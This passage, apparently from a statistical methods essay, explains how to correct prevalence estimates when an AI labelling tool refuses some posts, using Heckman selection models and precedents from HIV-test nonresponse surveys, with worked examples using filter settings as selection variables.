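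The equations show the same weakness. Without $Z$, the correction term depends only on the features already in the regression, and the relationship is almost linear. As $k$ rises from 0 to 1, coverage rises from 50% to 84% and $\lambda$ falls from 0.80 to 0.29. At $k = 0.5$, $\lambda$ is 0.51, where a straight line would give 0.54. The regression has to use that difference of 0.03 to separate the effect of refusals from the ordinary effect of the features.

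Econometricians have long known about this problem. *Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions* (2024) explains that without a selection variable, the standard model has no unique solution unless the analyst assumes a distribution for the errors. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) notes that both the two-step and maximum-likelihood estimates can then perform poorly. Both papers propose methods that need neither a selection variable nor normal errors, but the methods still require assumptions about the form of the equations.

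A selection variable provides evidence about how refused posts differ from answered ones without relying on the assumed shape of a curve. If posts are randomly assigned to a strict or a lenient safety setting, the two groups should contain the same share of hateful posts. If the labelled posts in the lenient group are hateful more often, the additional posts the tool answered under that setting must be hateful more often than the rest, provided that the setting does not change the labels themselves.

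### People who declined an HIV test

The closest precedent for correcting the bias from AI refusals is in surveys that offer HIV tests. People who know or suspect they have HIV may be more likely to decline, in which case the test results would be missing not at random (MNAR).

*Correcting HIV prevalence estimates for survey nonparticipation using Heckman-type selection models* (Bärnighausen, Bor and colleagues, 2011) uses a 2007 survey in Zambia in which 28% of the 7,146 eligible men did not take the HIV test. The main selection variable is the identity of the interviewer, because interviewers differ in how well they persuade people to take a test but cannot affect its result. Another is whether the visit took place on the first day of fieldwork in an area.

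Among men who took the test, 12% had HIV. Filling in the missing results from recorded characteristics also gave 12%, but the Heckman model gave 21%. The estimated correlation between taking the test and having HIV was −0.75 for men, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.18. The estimates showed no such correlation for women. The 21% figure falls within the worst-case bounds for men, which run from about 9% to 37%, but most of the increase from 12% depends on the model.

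Later analyses of the same survey produced quite different figures for men. *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* (McGovern, Bärnighausen and colleagues, 2015) compared three versions of the model, all with interviewer identity as the selection variable.

| Estimate for men in Zambia | HIV prevalence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Men with a test result | 12.1% | 11.0% to 13.3% |
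| Separate effect for each interviewer | 20.1% | 19.0% to 21.3% |
| Interviewer effects drawn from one distribution | 16.3% | 11.0% to 18.4% |
| The same, with a correction for bias in estimating $\rho$ | 15.5% | 10.2% to 17.9% |

The interval around 20.1% is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in $\rho$. The intervals in the last two rows account for this uncertainty and include 12.1%, so the missing tests may have caused no bias. The median interviewer had sought consent from only 25 men, too few to estimate that interviewer's effect reliably. The earlier approach had combined all interviewers with fewer than 50 interviews into one category.

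The same paper shows how the method can fail when the outcome is rare. In Ghana, where 1.6% of tested men had HIV, the maximum likelihood estimate of $\rho$ was close to 1. This implied that almost none of the men who declined testing had HIV, which the researchers considered implausible. A study of rare content could have the same problem.

Other work gives more support to the original result. Clark and Houle (2014), in *Validation, Replication, and Sensitivity Testing of Heckman-Type Selection Models to Adjust Estimates*, reproduced the Zambian adjustment and found the technique fairly robust to changes in specification. *On the assumption of bivariate normality in selection models* replaced the joint normal distribution with several copulas, functions that let the two errors depend on each other in different ways. The estimate for Zambian men was again 21%, with an interval from 16% to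 25%. However, the paper's simulations showed that the Heckman model can give biased results when the errors are not jointly normal.

The standard criticism is that no test on the observed data can validate the correction. *Adjusting for selection effects in epidemiologic studies* (Geneletti, Mason and Best, 2011), a commentary on the 2011 paper, points out that the estimate of $\rho$ depends entirely on the selection variable and the assumed distributions. It recommends treating a Heckman model as one scenario in a sensitivity analysis and suggests trying other selection variables.

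*Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* used gift vouchers offered to survey participants as a selection variable. Among women who took the HIV test, 27% had HIV. Assuming normally distributed errors, the corrected estimate was 35% with interviewers as the selection variable and 33% with vouchers. Changing the copula that links the errors raised the voucher estimate to 39%. In this case, the assumption about the errors mattered more than the choice of selection variable.

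*Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* (Palma, Marra and colleagues, 2022) found even greater sensitivity in Tanzania. Reweighting the tested men by their recorded characteristics gave a prevalence of 3.8%. The researchers then tried 19 copulas, and the estimates clustered at 4–5% and 6–8%. The best-fitting copula gave 7.9%, which implied that about a third of the untested men had HIV. Its good fit is some reason to prefer the higher cluster, but it cannot confirm how many of the untested men had HIV.

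Interviewer identity may not be a valid selection variable either. Palma and colleagues note that survey managers might send their best interviewers to difficult areas, which could link an interviewer's identity to local HIV rates. They recommend assigning interviewers at random. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model for Data Missing Not-at-Random*, analysed a survey in Botswana that had assigned them this way. HIV prevalence was 21.4% among people with a test result and an estimated 38.4% among those without one, giving an overall estimate of 24.7%.

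Researchers have occasionally been able to check a correction against known results. Reniers, Araya and colleagues (2009), in *Implications of the HIV testing protocol for refusal bias in seroprevalence surveys*, studied hospital patients in Addis Ababa, some of whom accepted HIV testing and counselling while others accepted only the test. The researchers treated the test-only results as missing and used a Heckman model to estimate HIV prevalence across both groups. The model's estimate was 23.1%, close to the observed 22.2%, while an ordinary probit model's was 17.7%. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison in one hospital, and it does not show whether the correction works for patients who refused altogether.

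### What could play the interviewer's part

Nobody seems to have applied a Heckman model to AI refusals yet. The main difficulty is finding a variable that affects whether the tool answers but not which label it gives. HIV surveys can use the interviewer's identity, because an interviewer can influence whether someone agrees to be tested but not whether they have HIV. A setting that makes an AI tool more willing to answer might also change the label it gives.

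A selection variable for refusals has to change the refusal rate noticeably, be unrelated to the content of the items, and leave the label or score of any given item unchanged. Researchers can check in the data whether a setting changes the refusal rate, and assigning settings at random makes them unrelated to content. Running the same items under both settings partly tests whether the setting changes labels or scores. Surveys that use interviewers as the selection variable have no equivalent of this last check.

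Good selection variables are hard to find in existing data. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) points to one solution from Moving to Opportunity, a US housing experiment. Its researchers created a selection variable by randomly varying how hard they tried to follow up with participants. Anyone who controls the calls to an AI tool can easily do something similar.

Researchers can easily assign instruction wordings at random. For example, they could truthfully state in half the prompts that the labels are for academic research. But telling the model that the posts come from a study of hate may make it refuse more of them and also call more borderline posts hateful. A wording that adds no information about the posts is less likely to change the labels, but may also have little effect on refusals.

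The method is almost useless if the wording has only a small effect on refusals. Suppose the tool refuses 7.6% of posts under one wording and 7.0% under another, with 5,000 posts assigned to each. The extra answers can add at most 0.6 percentage points to the share of all posts that the tool labels hateful. The standard error of the difference in that share between the two wordings is about 0.7 points, so we could learn almost nothing about the extra posts from the data.

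Official filter settings are the most promising candidate. In early 2024, Google's Gemini offered four levels, which Buscemi and Proverbio describe as ranging from no blocking to blocking anything with even slight potential to be unsafe. Because the filter is separate from the model, the same model writes the label at every level, and the label is unlikely to change unless the provider also changes the model or its instructions.

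A looser filter, however, does not prevent the model's own refusals, and the posts it lets through may be a poor guide to the posts the model refuses. If the filter is off by default, the researcher has to turn it on for some posts and deliberately lose labels. The researcher should also run both settings over the same period, with posts in random order, so that any change the provider makes affects both equally.

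Varying the number of attempts is closer to the housing experiment. The researcher could give some posts one attempt and others five, with the same prompt and model. If no filter scans the output, this should not affect the labels. But extra attempts provide evidence only about chance refusals.

Software wrappers probably fail the requirement about scores. They can change refusal rates a great deal, as LatchBio found with Fable 5.1, but they also give the model different instructions and tools, which can affect its scores directly. For example, a model might get 60% of its answered tasks right in one wrapper and 66% in another, even if its refusals are unrelated to difficulty.

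| | Wrapper 1 | Wrapper 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Tasks answered | 500 | 800 | 300 |
| Tasks solved | 300 | 528 | 228 |

An analyst who attributes the whole difference to refusals will conclude that the model solves 76% of the 300 extra tasks. Applying this rate to the 200 tasks that the model still refuses in the second wrapper gives an overall accuracy of 68%, higher than the model's accuracy in either wrapper. The analyst has mistaken the effect of the better instructions for evidence that refused tasks are easy.

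The same objection applies to many other settings evaluators might vary in the model they are testing. A labelling study has an advantage because people can check whether the labels changed.

### A worked example with two settings

Suppose the tool that labelled the 10,000 posts has a more lenient filter setting, which refuses 10% of hateful posts and 0.5% of the others. The researcher randomly assigns half the posts to each setting. The table scales each half up to 10,000 posts to make the counts easy to compare.

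| | Original setting | Lenient setting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts labelled | 1,400 | 1,800 | +400 |
| Other posts labelled | 7,840 | 7,960 | +120 |
| All posts labelled | 9,240 | 9,760 | +520 |
| Posts refused | 760 | 240 | −520 |
| Hateful share of labelled posts | 15.2% | 18.4% | +3.3 points |

The lenient setting adds 520 labels, of which 400 (76.9%) are hateful. The simplest correction assumes that the 240 posts still refused are hateful at the same rate:

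$$\frac{1800 + 0.769 \times 240}{10000} = 19.8\%$$

This is close to the true 20%.

According to Zhang and colleagues, this calculation is exact if the lenient setting multiplies every post's chance of refusal by the same factor. For instance, if every chance falls to a third of its original value, two thirds of the original refusals of each kind become answers, so the newly answered posts and the remaining refusals contain the same share of hateful posts. In the example, the chance falls to a third for hateful posts and to a quarter for the others. Hateful posts therefore make up a slightly larger share of the remaining refusals (83.3%) than of the new answers (76.9%), which makes the estimate a little low.

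The error can be much larger. If the lenient setting refused 25% of hateful posts and 0.5% of the others, it would add labels for 100 hateful posts and 120 harmless ones. Only 45.5% of the newly labelled posts would be hateful, compared with 92.6% of the 540 posts still refused, and the estimate would be 17.5%.

The lenient setting would also bias the result if it changed the labels themselves. If it wrongly flagged an extra 100 harmless posts as hateful, 96% of the newly labeled posts would appear hateful and the estimate would rise from 19.8% to 21.3%. The false labels would raise the estimate directly and also raise the estimated share of hateful posts among those still refused.

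Detecting such a small change requires checking many posts. Suppose the researcher labels posts under both settings and the label changes on 3% of them. With 500 posts, the standard error of the net change is about 0.8 points, which is too large to detect a one-point shift reliably. With 5,000 posts, it falls to about 0.25 points.

With 5,000 posts in each setting, the estimate of 19.8% has a standard error of about 0.85 percentage points. If the researcher can run both settings on all 10,000 posts, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points because the posts no longer differ between the settings. Random assignment is more useful when each run is expensive, as with long agent tasks.

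The full Heckman model assumes that whether a post gets an answer and whether it is hateful depend on two hidden normal variables, and it estimates their correlation from the same counts across the settings. In this example, the yes-or-no version of the model gives a correlation of about −0.78. This means that posts that are harder to get answers for are more likely to be hateful under the model, so the 240 remaining refusals should include a larger share of hateful posts than those the lenient setting added.

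| Method | Hateful share of the 240 posts still refused | Overall prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Same share as the newly answered posts | 76.9% | 19.8% |
| Heckman model | 93% | 20.2% |
| True values | 83.3% | 20.0% |

The two methods' estimates differ by 16 percentage points for the remaining refusals but by only 0.4 points for the overall prevalence, because the lenient setting leaves few posts unlabelled. If it had left 2,000 unlabelled, the same 16-point gap would make the prevalence estimates differ by more than three points. The Heckman model can include recorded features and several settings at once. The simpler calculation does not require normally distributed errors, and Zhang and colleagues extend it to features and to selection variables with many values.

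Neither method has direct evidence about posts that both settings refuse. If all 240 of these posts were harmless, the table of counts would be the same and the methods would still return 19.8% and 20.2%, but the true prevalence would be 18.0%. Zhang and colleagues also assume positivity, which does not hold if a tool always refuses certain posts.

The Addis Ababa study had a similar gap. When offered a test without counselling, 164 more patients agreed to take part, and Reniers and colleagues found that 49.6% of them had HIV, a far higher share than among the patients who accepted counselling. Another 215 patients, 13% of the total, refused both options. We could reasonably guess that their prevalence was high too, but the other patients' results cannot confirm it.

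Even without such a guess, the lenient setting narrows the worst-case bounds for the posts from 14.0–21.6% to 18.0–20.4%, if its labels are correct. To narrow them further, the researcher needs either to make an assumption about the 240 posts still unlabeled or to have people label some of them.
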